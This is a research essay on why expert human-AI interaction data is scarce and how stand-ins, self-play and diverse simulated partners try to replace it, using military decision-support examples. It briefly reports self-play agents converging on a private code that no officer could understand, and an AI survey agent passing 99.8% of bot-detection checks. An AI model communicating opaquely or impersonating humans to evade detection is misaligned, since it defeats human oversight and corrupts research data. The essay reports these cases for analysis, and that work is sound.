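# Why human interaction data is scarce for training AI that works with people, and whether synthetic data can fill the gap safely

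## What human interaction data is and what can stand in for it

Human interaction data is a step-by-step record of what people did while working on a task with an AI system or with each other. Developers use it to train AI systems that will work alongside people and to test how well those systems perform with a person involved. This data is scarce, especially from experts, so developers often replace the person with a program, called a stand-in. A stand-in can be a short script or a language model told to play a role, such as a colonel.

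In an air operations centre, a program can weigh aircraft, fuel, threats and timing, then recommend a course of action, meaning a sequence of moves that serves the commander's intent. A staff officer accepts, questions or overrides the recommendation. The US Air Force tried this in 2025 with American, British and Canadian operators, in an experiment called DASH 3. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the AI tools produced courses of action in under a minute and that the best tool reached 97% viability, while people working by hand took about 19 minutes and reached 48%. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) adds that the 97% came from a single vendor, which had cleaned up the data beforehand, and that the sprint lasted two weeks. The Pentagon still went on to launch Agent Network in June 2026. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network'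 to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says the system gives commanders options within seconds and leaves every decision to them.

All of those figures measure the options. What did the officers do with them? Human interaction data has to answer that.

### What a recorded exchange contains

A trajectory is a sequence of situations with the action taken in each. Suppose the program recommends sending a tanker aircraft by a northern route. The record begins with what the officer can see: the map, the fuel margin, the minutes left, and how the program's last few recommendations turned out. Her first action is to ask why the southern route is worse. The program's answer changes her situation, and forty seconds later she overrides the recommendation and sends the tanker south.

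The closest controlled military experiment to this is much simpler. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, showed 236 West Point cadets ten aircraft each and asked whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds the cadets then got advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could confirm or revise their answer. They revised nearly twice as often when told the adviser was thoroughly tested (a rate of 0.085, against 0.046 for an adviser still in testing). Members of the public of similar age and education barely responded to that description (0.117 against 0.114). So it matters whose behaviour is recorded, and cadets are not yet staff officers. The advice was also random, and the adviser never responded to the cadets. A real exchange has more turns, each depending on the one before.

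This is why neither text nor records of people working alone can stand in for interaction data. Records of officers planning by hand, for example, never show an officer deciding whether to believe a machine's recommendation. People also behave differently when a teammate is a machine. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) compared all-human teams with human-AI teams on a remote-control task and found that people made significantly more control actions when they had an AI teammate, apparently to make up for its perceived faults.

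Telling people that a teammate is a computer may be enough to change how they behave. Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, put three-person crews in a drone simulator and told half of them that their pilot was a computer, though the pilot was always human. The crews who were told this rated the pilot a better teammate and sent more suggestions (696 against 511), although the evidence on suggestions was weak and team scores did not differ. What people know about an AI also affects how they work with it. In a surveillance task with 60 people, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, found that reading documentation about the AI helped people adopt good strategies fastest but also made them too cautious to score highly.

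The data therefore describes a person and an AI together, and it can become outdated when either changes. Few studies follow a pair long enough to observe such changes. Of the 50 works that *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviewed, 23 used single-shot designs in which neither adapts, and only seven showed the person and the AI adapting to each other.

### The basic terms, on one example

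Reduce the officer's choice to three buttons: accept, question, override.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. When the fuel margin is thin, the officer's policy might be to question the recommended route 50% of the time, override it 30% of the time and accept it 20% of the time. Nobody can observe her policy directly, and a record of her choices is only a sample from it. The program also has a policy for choosing which route to recommend.

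Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trying actions and scoring the results. The program recommends a route, the officer presses a button, the mission earns points, and training makes the better-scoring recommendations more likely. Much of the demand for stand-ins arises because this can take an enormous number of rounds, and each one needs someone to press the button.

Behaviour cloning ignores the score and trains a policy to predict what the person did. For choices among a fixed set of actions, the usual penalty is −ln π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability the policy assigns to the action a that the person took in situation s (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). If the officer pressed override, the penalty is 0.69 when the policy gave override a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 when it gave 0.9. Training lowers the average penalty over the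 recorded choices.

Self-play needs no records of human interaction. One copy of an agent recommends routes, another copy presses the buttons, and they share a score. But the two copies can settle on a private code in which, for example, recommending the northern route twice means "override this". The pair scores well, but no officer would understand the code. According to *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026), agents that train together often converge on opaque strategies that work only with their training partners.

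Distribution shift is a difference between the situations or people in the training data and those encountered in use. Suppose a copy of the officer is trained on data from an exercise in which the program was right nine times out of ten, and a new version of the program is right only six times out of ten. Real officers start pressing "question", while the copy keeps accepting.

### How small copying errors compound

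A copy can also cause its own distribution shift. Suppose it presses the wrong button once in a hundred steps. Eventually it accepts a route that the officer would have overridden, and the tanker ends up short of fuel in the wrong place. The officer was never in that position, so the records don't show what she would do there. The copy's next choice is close to a guess, and a bad guess takes it even further from the situations in the records.

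If the copy has a chance e of slipping at each of H steps and never gets back on track, a slip spoils that step and every later one, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most e × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1), or roughly eH²/2. With e at 0.01, the copy spoils on average about half a step in a ten-step exchange and about 37 steps in a hundred-step exchange. If it recovered at once from each slip, it would spoil an average of one step in a hundred. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) credits the general result, a loss of order eH², to Ross and Bagnell in 2010, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains it as "the inability to get back on track once the learner makes a mistake".

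That is the worst case, and theorists now disagree about how often it arises. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reviews work in which errors compound less when actions are chosen from a fixed set, such as the three buttons, and may not compound at all with a different training loss. But *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that for continuous actions, such as moving a control stick, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system.

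An officer who presses buttons may still be hard to copy, though this should be the easy case. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that error grew strongly with task length in its behaviour-cloning experiments, and suggests that this happens more because the copy cannot represent the expert's policy than because there are too few examples. This is a problem for copying people, because an officer draws on things like a phone call, a bad night's sleep and last year's exercise. If none of that is in the record, more records of the same kind will not supply it.

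The standard remedy is dataset aggregation, or DAgger, which *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) tested on a racing game and on Super Mario. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the loop: the copy acts, the expert gives the correct action for the situations the copy reached, and the copy trains again with those answers added to the data. This takes more of the expert's time, which is also in short supply.

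*Physical AI* (2026) warns that low copying error does not guarantee success once a policy acts on its own. A stand-in for people can likewise do well on held-out data, the human data that developers keep out of training for testing, and still drift from how people behave over a full exchange. A claim about a stand-in's fidelity, meaning how closely its behaviour matches that of the people it replaces, is therefore of little use without saying how fidelity was measured.

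### Four ways to make a stand-in

The oldest way is to build a model of human thinking by hand. The Air Force Research Laboratory's Synthetic Teammate, a project well under way by 2010, played the pilot in the same drone simulator, exchanging typed messages with a human navigator and a human photographer. It ran on ACT-R, a theory of human cognition written as a computer program, which keeps remembered facts separate from skills and represents skills as if-then rules called productions. Franz Inc.'s *Synthetic Teammate* describes an early version with more than 1,500 productions and 58,000 facts. By the time of the final report by Cooke and her co-authors, the model had 2,400 productions and a 58,000-word vocabulary. One stated aim, years before today's language models, was to reduce the number of participants needed for experiments and training events. The developers still relied on human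 data, in the form of chat logs from all-human crews.

Researchers can also train the stand-in on records of human behaviour, usually by behaviour cloning. The result is called a human proxy. If it is meant to copy a particular person or type of person, including their traits and reactions, it is usually called a human digital twin.

Other developers use no human records. They train an agent through self-play or with a partner population, which is a varied set of artificial teammates. They hope that an agent that copes with many odd partners will also cope with a human. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) cites evidence that models of humans improve team performance and that varied partners help an agent generalise, but notes that little testing has been done in settings where a person and an AI act independently in a shared space.

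Biswas and colleagues object that the partners in such populations are typically static, while people keep adjusting. Their method starts with hand-designed partners that have fixed habits, then trains other partners to adapt to those, and finally trains the agent against the adaptive partners.

The newest way to replace human interaction data is to give a language model a role and let it respond. This is one of the ideas behind EMHAT, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. A language model that plays the person talking to an AI system is called a simulated user. It needs no new recordings, but most of the text it learned from doesn't show people deciding whether to trust a machine.

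*Leveraging Synthetic Data Generation for Military Decision Support Enhancement* (Bruzzone, Battista and colleagues, 2024) deals mainly with artificial images and with data that reproduces the statistics of a real dataset. This is the ordinary military meaning of synthetic data. It differs from synthetic interaction data, since a realistic image of a tank does not help predict how an officer will behave.

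### Training with a stand-in and testing with one

Suppose a stand-in accepts thin-margin routes more readily than officers do. A program trained with it is not rewarded for explaining its fuel figures, so in the operations centre it recommends routes without explanation, and officers reject them. Testing the program with real officers before anyone relies on it would reveal this problem.

An unrealistic training partner may do no harm. Biswas and colleagues trained their agent with entirely artificial partners, and it still achieved higher task success than rival methods when it played a cooking game with 25 people. A training partner does not have to resemble a person, as long as what the agent learns from it carries over to working with people.

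In a test, unlike in training, the stand-in's purpose is to resemble real people. The same over-accepting stand-in gives a faulty program a good score, so nobody looks for the fault and the program goes into service with it. Using one stand-in for both training and testing is worse, because the program has been trained to suit the partner that grades it.

The Synthetic Teammate was an early example of this problem. Cooke and colleagues report that it scored 889 as a pilot over 120 test runs with simple software agents as its crewmates, well above the average of about 765 for novice human pilots. With real crewmates it scored 608, below the novices and far below an expert's 854, even though the researchers had given people a template for their messages because the model struggled with the range of things they typed. Some of the drop may be due to malfunction, since the model stopped responding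 in four missions and the researchers filled in those scores statistically. Still, the tests with software agents alone would have ranked it above the novices.

Researchers disagree about how far stand-ins can replace records of real human interaction. Some think an agent can learn teamwork without human data if its artificial partners are varied enough. Others want a handful of human examples, which developers can then multiply into as many as training requires. A newer view is that language models have learned from enough human writing to play roles such as an officer or a customer on request. A fourth view, opposed to the other three, is that high-stakes systems need real people, even if stand-ins work elsewhere.

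## Why expert decision data is hard to collect

*Synthetically Generating Human-like Data for Sequential Decision Making Tasks* (Brandt and Dasgupta, 2023), a paper from the US Naval Research Laboratory, describes why expert decision data is hard to collect. Participants are hard to recruit, and those who sign up usually need considerable training before their choices are reliable. The data is also difficult to verify unless another expert inspects it.

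DARPA's In the Moment programme faced the difficulties of collecting expert decision data. It tries to make AI systems decide as trusted experts would in cases where the experts themselves disagree. It focuses on triage, which means deciding which casualties to treat first. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) set out a three-and-a-half-year plan, with 24 months on small-unit triage and 18 on mass-casualty events.

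### Recruiting people who are on duty

In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues recruited 75 people at two sites, the Virginia Air National Guard in Richmond and the Army's 25th Infantry Division at Schofield Barracks in Hawaii. They analysed data from 64 of them and give no reason for the difference. Of the 75, 52 were combat medics. The rest were seven emergency medical technicians, six nurses, six physician assistants, three paramedics and one person with no job listed. This is a respectable sample for learning how combat medics decide, but a developer who wants to know how physician assistants decide has at most six people to learn from.

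Expert decision data is hard to collect partly for legal reasons. The Department of Defense's *Directorate of Human Research Protections (DOHRP)* page lists the two main documents: 32 CFR 219, the Pentagon's version of the Common Rule, which protects research participants across US federal agencies, and DoD Instruction 3216.02, which puts that rule into practice.

A university team with Pentagon money that wants to study the same medics needs approval from its institutional review board, the university's ethics committee. Michigan State University's *MSU HRPP Manual Section 2-2-A*, which follows the Instruction as amended in July 2025, lists further requirements. A federal official reviews the study again, even if it is exempt from full ethics review, and the medics' command has to agree. A questionnaire usually needs approval from another office after the ethics board has finished, and a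 survey that crosses military components, such as one recruiting from both the Air National Guard and the Army, needs still more review.

USAMRDC's *A Primer for Conducting Department of Defense (DOD) Funded Human Research* (2022), a guide from the Army's medical research command, advises outsiders to find a military collaborator who knows the requirements of the service involved. It also states that superiors may not influence anyone to take part and must stay out of the room during recruitment and consent. A study that carries more than minimal risk and recruits in groups needs an independent ombudsperson. Consent forms must warn of any risk to a participant's security clearance or fitness for duty, which includes being available to do the job.

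Service members face strict limits on payment for taking part in research. Off duty, they can accept payment if the ethics board approves, but the money may not come directly from a federal source. On duty, they can receive up to $50 for a blood draw and nothing for general participation, so researchers can't pay an on-duty medic to spend an afternoon making triage decisions for a study.

Cadets are easier to reach than medics in Hawaii, and Kahn and colleagues used them for their aircraft-identification study. But the US Military Academy at West Point has its own regulation (USMA, 2025), which counts cadets as on duty at all times except when on leave. Researchers can offer them food or extra credit. The extra credit may not exceed 3% of a course grade, however many studies a cadet joins, and cadets who decline must have another way to earn it for the same effort. Recruiting or collecting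 data in class time generally needs an exception from the Dean. Cadets must also be thinking clearly to consent, and the regulation counts high stress and insufficient sleep as impairments, which may exclude many cadets during exam week.

These rules exist because a private cannot easily say no to a captain, and because people who feel obliged to take part are unlikely to give their best decisions. But they also rule out the usual fix for a shortage of participants, which is to pay more. Under the West Point regulation, an incentive for active-duty members must be too small to attract anyone who would not otherwise take part. Researchers mainly need duty time, and the commanders who control it have other uses for it.

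Secrecy makes this data even harder to collect. Classified research on people needs an additional Pentagon review, and only those with the right clearance can take part or see the records afterwards. Research on much of what an air operations centre does would be classified.

### Teaching the task before recording it

People's first choices in an unfamiliar program mostly show that they don't yet know what each button does. A combat medic already knows triage, which helps, but still has to learn the program's interface.

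*Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning of Team Policies from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2022) describes a small data collection at Rice University. Thirty-three people worked on a web page with an AI teammate shown as a robot. In one task, the two partners had to lift each box together and carry it to a flag. In the other, each could carry a rubbish bag alone, so the pair worked more efficiently by going for different bags. Each person did a tutorial and then nine sessions. The first two sessions of each task were practice, which left five recorded sessions per person, or 165 trajectories in total.

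The 66 runs of the box task lasted 68 steps on average, which makes about 4,500 recorded choices. The task has nearly 39,000 possible arrangements of partners and boxes, and counting the person's intended destination raises this to around 200,000 situations. People visit only a small part of these, so the coverage is better than the ratio suggests. But the task takes place on a grid of only seven squares by seven, and an air operations centre has many more possible situations.

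Researchers need to know where each person intends to go because two partners heading for different boxes can look much like two partners who are confused about the controls. Seo and Unhelkar therefore periodically asked participants to select their next destination. Asking takes time, and it also changed the task a little because the instructions told people that choosing destinations could help them finish faster.

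A program can fill in some of the missing intentions. In new runs of the box task, the method got the destination wrong at 14% of steps when every step of the training runs was labeled with a stated destination, and at 20% when only a fifth of those labels were available. In the bag task, the same reduction in labels raised the error from 30% to 42%. Whether the extra error is acceptable depends on how much the developer needs to know about why people act. When an officer overrides a recommendation, the reason is most of what a developer would want to learn.

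Even 75 minutes of practice may be too little to make someone an expert. In *Asynchronous Training of Mixed-Role Human Actors in a Partially-Observable Environment*, Chang, Jensen and colleagues (2024) at MIT Lincoln Laboratory used a restaurant game in which a waiter recommends dishes to a chef and neither can see everything the other sees. Most of the waiters trained for 75 minutes, some with a human chef and some with a program, while a comparison group got only a printed slideshow. When all of the waiters then played with human chefs, the training had made no significant difference.

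The study had only 52 volunteers across all roles, and the researchers suspect that random scenarios and a change in what waiters could see between training and testing also made the result less clear. They also could not rule out the simplest explanation, that waiters were still improving when the 75 minutes ran out, because the game scored only the pair. They recommend that later studies add proficiency checks.

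This is awkward for anyone collecting data, because 75 minutes is already a lot to ask of a nurse on shift. If people are still learning during the recording, a model trained on it to stand in for them will also copy their learning and confusion.

### Checking an expert's answers

Seo and Unhelkar could class 17% of the recorded runs in the box-moving task as suboptimal because the task has an objective standard for a good run, which a computer can apply. Hard triage decisions have no such standard, so nobody can grade them the same way.

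Suppose one medic treats a badly wounded stranger before a less badly wounded member of her own unit, and another medic does the reverse. The second medic may have been careless, or he may give loyalty more weight. How far a person favours their own unit is one of the four attributes that the In the Moment programme measured, so a reviewer who "corrected" his decision would be deleting the kind of difference the programme set out to collect.

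For its In the Moment program, DARPA borrowed a way of evaluating algorithms from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where the edge of an organ lies, so researchers compare an algorithm's outline with the range of outlines that experts draw. If the algorithm's outlines fall within that range over many trials, researchers call its performance comparable to a human's. DARPA planned to evaluate decisions the same way, by giving people and algorithms the same scenarios and checking whether the algorithms' answers fell within the range of human answers.

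This is sensible, but it requires many experts. If ten medics face the same choice and six treat the stranger first, the true share among all medics could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to a little over 80%. With 100 medics and the same split, the range shrinks to roughly 50% to 70%, but that covers only one scenario. When experts' decisions vary widely, almost any decision falls within their range, including a careless one. Giving the same person the same scenario twice would catch some carelessness without anyone having to judge who was right, but it would make the session longer.

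The programme also needed experts as judges. Under DARPA's published plan, triage professionals would review decisions without knowing whether they came from a person, an algorithm matched to human attributes or an ordinary algorithm, and would then choose whom to trust with the job. The programme therefore needed people from the same scarce profession both to make decisions and to judge them.

### Online participants who may not be people

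A large online panel can finish a task overnight, but most of its members will not be medics or staff officers. Recently, there has also been some doubt about whether panel members are human.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that fills in surveys by itself. He tested it against the checks that researchers use to keep out bots and inattentive people, including instructions to follow, logic puzzles and questions designed to expose nonhuman respondents. The agent passed 99.8% of these checks.

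That shows what an agent can do once someone has built it, but not how often agents turn up in real panels, and researchers disagree about how serious the problem is in practice. Separately, some human participants get a language model to write their answers. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) studied this practice with open-ended questions in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*. One concern is that the answers become more alike (homogenisation).

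Responses written by language models make opinion survey data less varied and perhaps throw off a percentage, but they could do more harm in interaction data. A developer who trains a stand-in on contaminated records is copying a language model's imitation of a person while believing the behavior is human. If the held-out data comes from the same panel, the stand-in will pass its test because it does resemble that data. A task with timed moves may be harder to fake than a questionnaire, but AI agents can operate web pages, so timing is not a reliable safeguard. Collecting data in a supervised room, as at Schofield Barracks, mostly solves the problem.

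### How many people a comparison needs

Expert time costs money even where the rules allow payment. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025), Kapania, Ballard and colleagues interviewed 29 AI practitioners and responsible-AI experts in 2024. One was automating red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking an AI system to find its faults. This practitioner said that red-teaming by hand often meant hiring cybersecurity experts who each spent up to 45 minutes with the system to produce a single sample.

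At that rate, a thousand samples take 750 hours, or about 19 weeks of full-time work for one expert. Kapania and colleagues paid their own interviewees $75 for a session of 40 to 60 minutes. At the same price, a thousand samples would cost $56,000 to $84,000, and good security experts may well charge more. A large AI company can afford that once, but another interviewee worked at an organisation where dozens of teams evaluated models every week, so the cost would recur. This helps explain why the red-teamer found a "cheap and dirty" automated version attractive.

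How much data does a developer need, though? Suppose crews succeed on 70% of missions with the current version of a program, and the developer hopes that a new version raises this to 80%. Half the officers get the old version and half the new one, and each makes one decision that either succeeds or fails. The usual standard accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there, and asks for an 80% chance of detecting one that is. The number of officers needed in each group is then

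n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The middle bracket measures how much individual outcomes vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the gap the developer wants to detect. Halving that gap therefore roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

Confirming a ten-point improvement, which most developers would welcome, takes about 580 officers. In the Moment analysed 64 people. With two groups of 32 and one decision per person, the smallest improvement it could reliably detect would be from a 70% success rate to about 95%.

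The obvious reply is to have each officer make many decisions. This helps less than it seems to, because one person's decisions resemble each other. A cautious officer is cautious on Tuesday as well. If ρ is the correlation between two decisions by the same person and m is the number of decisions each person makes, the total number of decisions has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. In officers per group, that comes to:

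| Decisions per officer | If ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 | 290 |
| 4 | 94 | 138 |
| 20 | 42 | 97 |
| Unlimited | 29 | 87 |

With a correlation of 0.3, the developer still needs 97 officers per group if each makes twenty decisions, and at least 87 however many decisions each one makes. Past a certain point, longer sessions with the same officers add little, and the study needs more officers.

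Where possible, it is better to have every participant work with both versions, so that cautious participants are compared with themselves. In the Moment used a similar design, in which 64 participants each rated several AI decision-makers. The resulting 256 ratings were enough to show that people trusted an AI more when its choices were closer to their own. However, an officer whom the first version let down will remember that when using the second. Varying the order evens this out on average, but the developer is still measuring officers who have just used the other version.

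Even large studies run short of human data. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 241 people played Hanabi, a cooperative card game, with AI partners. Beforehand, each pairing of AI agents had played 125 games on a single computer. Only eight of the agents could be tested with people because of the number of games needed for statistical power.

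Data is plentiful for Hanabi because hobbyists who play it online have left records of hundreds of thousands of games. They taught themselves the rules and play for fun, and researchers don't need a commander's support to recruit them. The server logs every move, and the final score gives a rough idea of who played well. Few combat medics practice mass-casualty triage online in their spare time, and a score would not settle whether they had made the right decisions.

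### Records that go out of date

Even if the developer does get all 580 officers, the program will probably have changed by the time the analysis is done. Seo and Unhelkar list changes in team membership and in how teams work among the reasons large records of teamwork are hard to build. When one team member is an AI, a software update can change both at once.

Some parts of a record of expert decisions stay accurate longer than others. The way a medic ranks casualties without advice probably changes slowly, over years of training and experience, but her response to a recommendation can change in an afternoon because it depends on what she thinks of the recommender.

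The cadets in the study by Kahn and colleagues were more willing to revise their answers for an adviser described as thoroughly tested. If a developer records officers while a program is still on trial and builds a stand-in for them from those records, the stand-in will be harder to persuade than the officers are once the program has passed its trials. This will happen even if the program's advice stays the same, because the program is now described as tested.

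AI models have gone through several generations since DARPA announced In the Moment in March 2022. The language models that McVay and colleagues later tested included some from Mistral and DeepSeek, companies that did not exist when the program was announced. The profiles of how medics decide can still be used when the models change, and the matching of AI to human attributes did carry over from one model to another. The trust ratings are harder to reuse because they are reactions to the particular decisions that participants saw.

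Developers could at least save each trajectory together with the program's version, its recent track record and what the person knew about it, so that later users could judge which parts still apply. Recording these details takes very little effort compared with finding the officer.

### Ways to collect more

When real command tasks are secret and commanders are busy, one option is to build a similar task that anyone can do. McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, began work on such a testbed at the US company Sonalysts. They modeled it on Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a Pentagon concept for linking the sensors of all the services so that commanders can act within hours instead of days. The testbed was meant to require the same kind of teamwork but be unclassified and usable by people with little or no military background.

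The researchers invited 13 colleagues with military experience to say what it should contain, and 12 completed the survey. These experts were happy with a substitute task as long as it made teams work through a lot of incoming data to reach complex decisions. When asked how the new kind of command team is structured, five of the twelve gave some version of "I don't know", which was the most common answer.

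That was not their fault, since the concept was still emerging, and the researchers had expected it. But it points to a difficulty that no testbed can remove, because developers want records of experts doing a job with AI before the job exists in that form, when nobody is yet an expert in it.

An open testbed also widens the pool mainly by letting in people who are not experts. Sometimes that will be fine, but members of the public barely responded to the "thoroughly tested" label that influenced the cadets, so a developer who had relied on the public would have concluded that the label doesn't matter. It is probably best to find the faults in the interface and scenarios with easily recruited volunteers, then use the experts' time on a version that works. Several laboratories using the same testbed could also pool their records, which would help with the numbers in the table above.

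Scheduling is an easier problem to solve. A human team can train together only when everyone is available, and Chang and colleagues wanted to know whether a program could replace a missing teammate so that people could train whenever it suited them. Their own study was hard to schedule because it needed 14 practised chefs who could come back on another day, and the researchers had to choose them by availability.

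They also recorded the chefs without waiters, by having each chef play both roles. This solved the scheduling problem but made the data somewhat worse, because a chef who has also been the waiter knows things a real chef would not. The researchers warn that this could mislead a program trained on the records.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to records of people working with an AI, because the partner is a program that can run at any hour. A medic could do twenty minutes after a night shift instead of two hours on a day that suits the laboratory. Somebody would have to check that it was the medic and that she had learned the task, but this seems to require little more than a secure login and a short proficiency test. Of the three remedies, this looks the easiest to adopt soon, though it doesn't remove the need for a commander's approval.

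Logging real exercises is the most promising way to collect this data. The officers are already there, they know their equipment, and their command has set aside the time. The human-subject rules may not apply to the original recording. According to Michigan State University's manual, the rules do not cover operational tests, nor do they cover evaluations of Pentagon programmes whose results go only to the officials who run or oversee those programmes.

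Training a company's product on the same logs is a different use and would probably need a separate decision. At West Point, research on existing data without personal identifiers does not count as research on human subjects, but removing names may not be enough to hide who the officers are. The academy's regulation warns that people in small groups are easier to identify, which would apply to a staff with only one tanker planner. The regulation also forbids research on certain compulsory records, such as those of misconduct hearings, even with the names removed, because the people in them never consented. Exercises are also compulsory, so if other commands applied the same reasoning, a developer could use the logs only if the officers had agreed beforehand.

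A log records that an officer overrode the recommendation and sent the tanker south, but not why. It also covers only one officer in one situation, so her decision can't be compared with what other experts would have done. The organisers could fix both problems by running several crews through the same scenario and occasionally stopping to ask for their reasons, as Seo and Unhelkar did with their boxes. But that would lose the main advantage of logging, which is that it takes no extra time from the officers.

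## The view that AI can learn teamwork without human data

If expert records are this hard to collect, a developer may prefer to do without them. The argument is that an agent can learn to work with people by training with many different partners. If it trains with only one, it picks up that partner's habits and fails with anyone whose habits differ. With many partners, a habit that suits one fails with another, so the agent can score well with all of them only by watching what each partner does and adapting. It should then be able to adapt to a person too, as long as human behaviour falls within the range that the training partners cover.

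If that is right, varied simulated partners can replace recordings of people, and may even be better. Recordings of thirty medics show at most thirty ways of doing triage, while a computer can keep generating new partners.

Researchers have tested this view mainly in Overcooked, a cooking game that Carroll, Shah and colleagues adapted from a commercial video game for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or use whatever is in front of them. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving hatch, which earns both of them 20 points. Cooks who misread each other block the corridor, or both fetch a dish when the pot still needs an onion. In *Unifying Partner and Environment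 Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report that more than 700 papers use the game to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners.

### Why self-play fails with people

By 2019, self-play had produced agents that could compete with human experts at Go and Dota. Carroll and colleagues argued that this worked because those games are competitive. An agent can plan for its opponent's best move, and if the opponent does something worse, the agent gains. In a shared task, a partner's mistake hurts them both. In one of their examples, the agent chooses a branch that would earn them 8 points with a perfect partner, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1, the lowest possible score.

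Their self-play agents also had habits that people don't share. In a ring-shaped kitchen, where the cooks can circle either way, an agent usually kept to one direction and collided with the human repeatedly until the human gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, the agents used only the top one. An agent would wait for the human to serve the soup from it while the human was filling the other.

To test whether human data would help, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They trained a model to imitate the players in half of the recordings, then trained a new agent with that model as its partner. Sixty online workers then each played with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the imitation model outscored the self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two.

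This result supported using human data, especially since the clone was crude. It sometimes repeated the same useless move, so the researchers had to make it act at random whenever it got stuck. But they noted that the improvement might have come only from the clone's erratic behavior, which exposes its training partner to a wider range of situations than a self-play agent would. They thought this unlikely, because training in a small population should also have made agents more robust, yet those agents still had trouble with people. But they couldn't rule it out, and suggested training one agent on many kitchens to see if self-play would then work.

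### Fictitious co-play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) aimed to get a variety of partners without human data in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. Their method, fictitious co-play, begins with 32 agents that each learn by self-play from a different random starting point. These agents never play each other, so some may learn to circle the ring clockwise and others anticlockwise. The researchers save each agent before training, when it reaches half of its final score, and at the end of training. This gives 96 partners, ranging from untrained to fully trained. A new agent then plays with partners drawn at random from this pool and learns to score as well as it can with all of them. The partners no longer learn, so only the new agent adapts.

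The half-trained and untrained partners were essential. When the researchers left them out of training, deliveries per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a clone of human players, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner. The number of agents mattered less. With the clone, deliveries per game were 8.4 when starting from 4 agents, 10.6 from 32 and 10.8 from 128.

In the test with people, 114 online participants each played 20 one-minute games with agents from all the training methods. They earned $4 plus 10 cents for every soup. Teams delivered more soups with the fictitious co-play agent than with any other agent, including one trained with a human clone. Participants also preferred it to every other agent, although the preference over the clone-trained agent was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved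 out of their way".

Training with artificial partners beat training with a small amount of human data. The rival method's clone learned from half of 25 recorded games, or about 50 minutes of play at the speed of the later trial. A clone made from 50 hours of play might have done better. The winning method also relied on a little human data, because the researchers chose its population size by testing it with a second clone. Even so, its agent never trained with a person or a copy of one, and it worked better with strangers than the best existing method did. This result largely supports the view that AI can learn teamwork without human data.

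### Choosing partners on purpose

Fictitious co-play gets its variety largely by chance, since nothing prevents two of the 32 agents from learning the same habits. Later methods are designed to find useful partners.

Another approach is to search for partners that the agent handles badly and train with them, but the search can find saboteurs or partners that stand in a corner and do nothing. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by searching for the partner with the largest regret, which is the partner's score with a copy of itself minus its score with the agent. A partner that does nothing scores zero with anyone, so its regret is zero. The candidates come from GAMMA, a partner generator introduced in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) and trained here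 only on simulated players. In a test with 40 people, the new method scored 38% higher than the previous best in a kitchen with two possible soups, but the difference in a simpler kitchen was not significant.

In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead penalised the training partners for coming near certain situations, such as standing on a particular square. A partner that has to avoid the short route finds another, and the agent learns to work with partners that take either route. In a trial with 40 people, their agent scored highest in all five original kitchens.

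Another experiment used a game in which four players must each reach a different goal. There are 24 ways to assign the goals, and agents that train separately tend to settle on different ones. Fictitious co-play agents scored 987 with copies of themselves but 236 with strangers, while the blocking method scored 957 with strangers. The simpler kind of variety in fictitious co-play was not enough even for four players, which is a concern for an operations centre with dozens of staff.

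### Training in many kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, ran the kind of experiment that Carroll and colleagues had suggested. They still used self-play, training a single agent with copies of itself, but varied the kitchen using a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens in which the task is possible.

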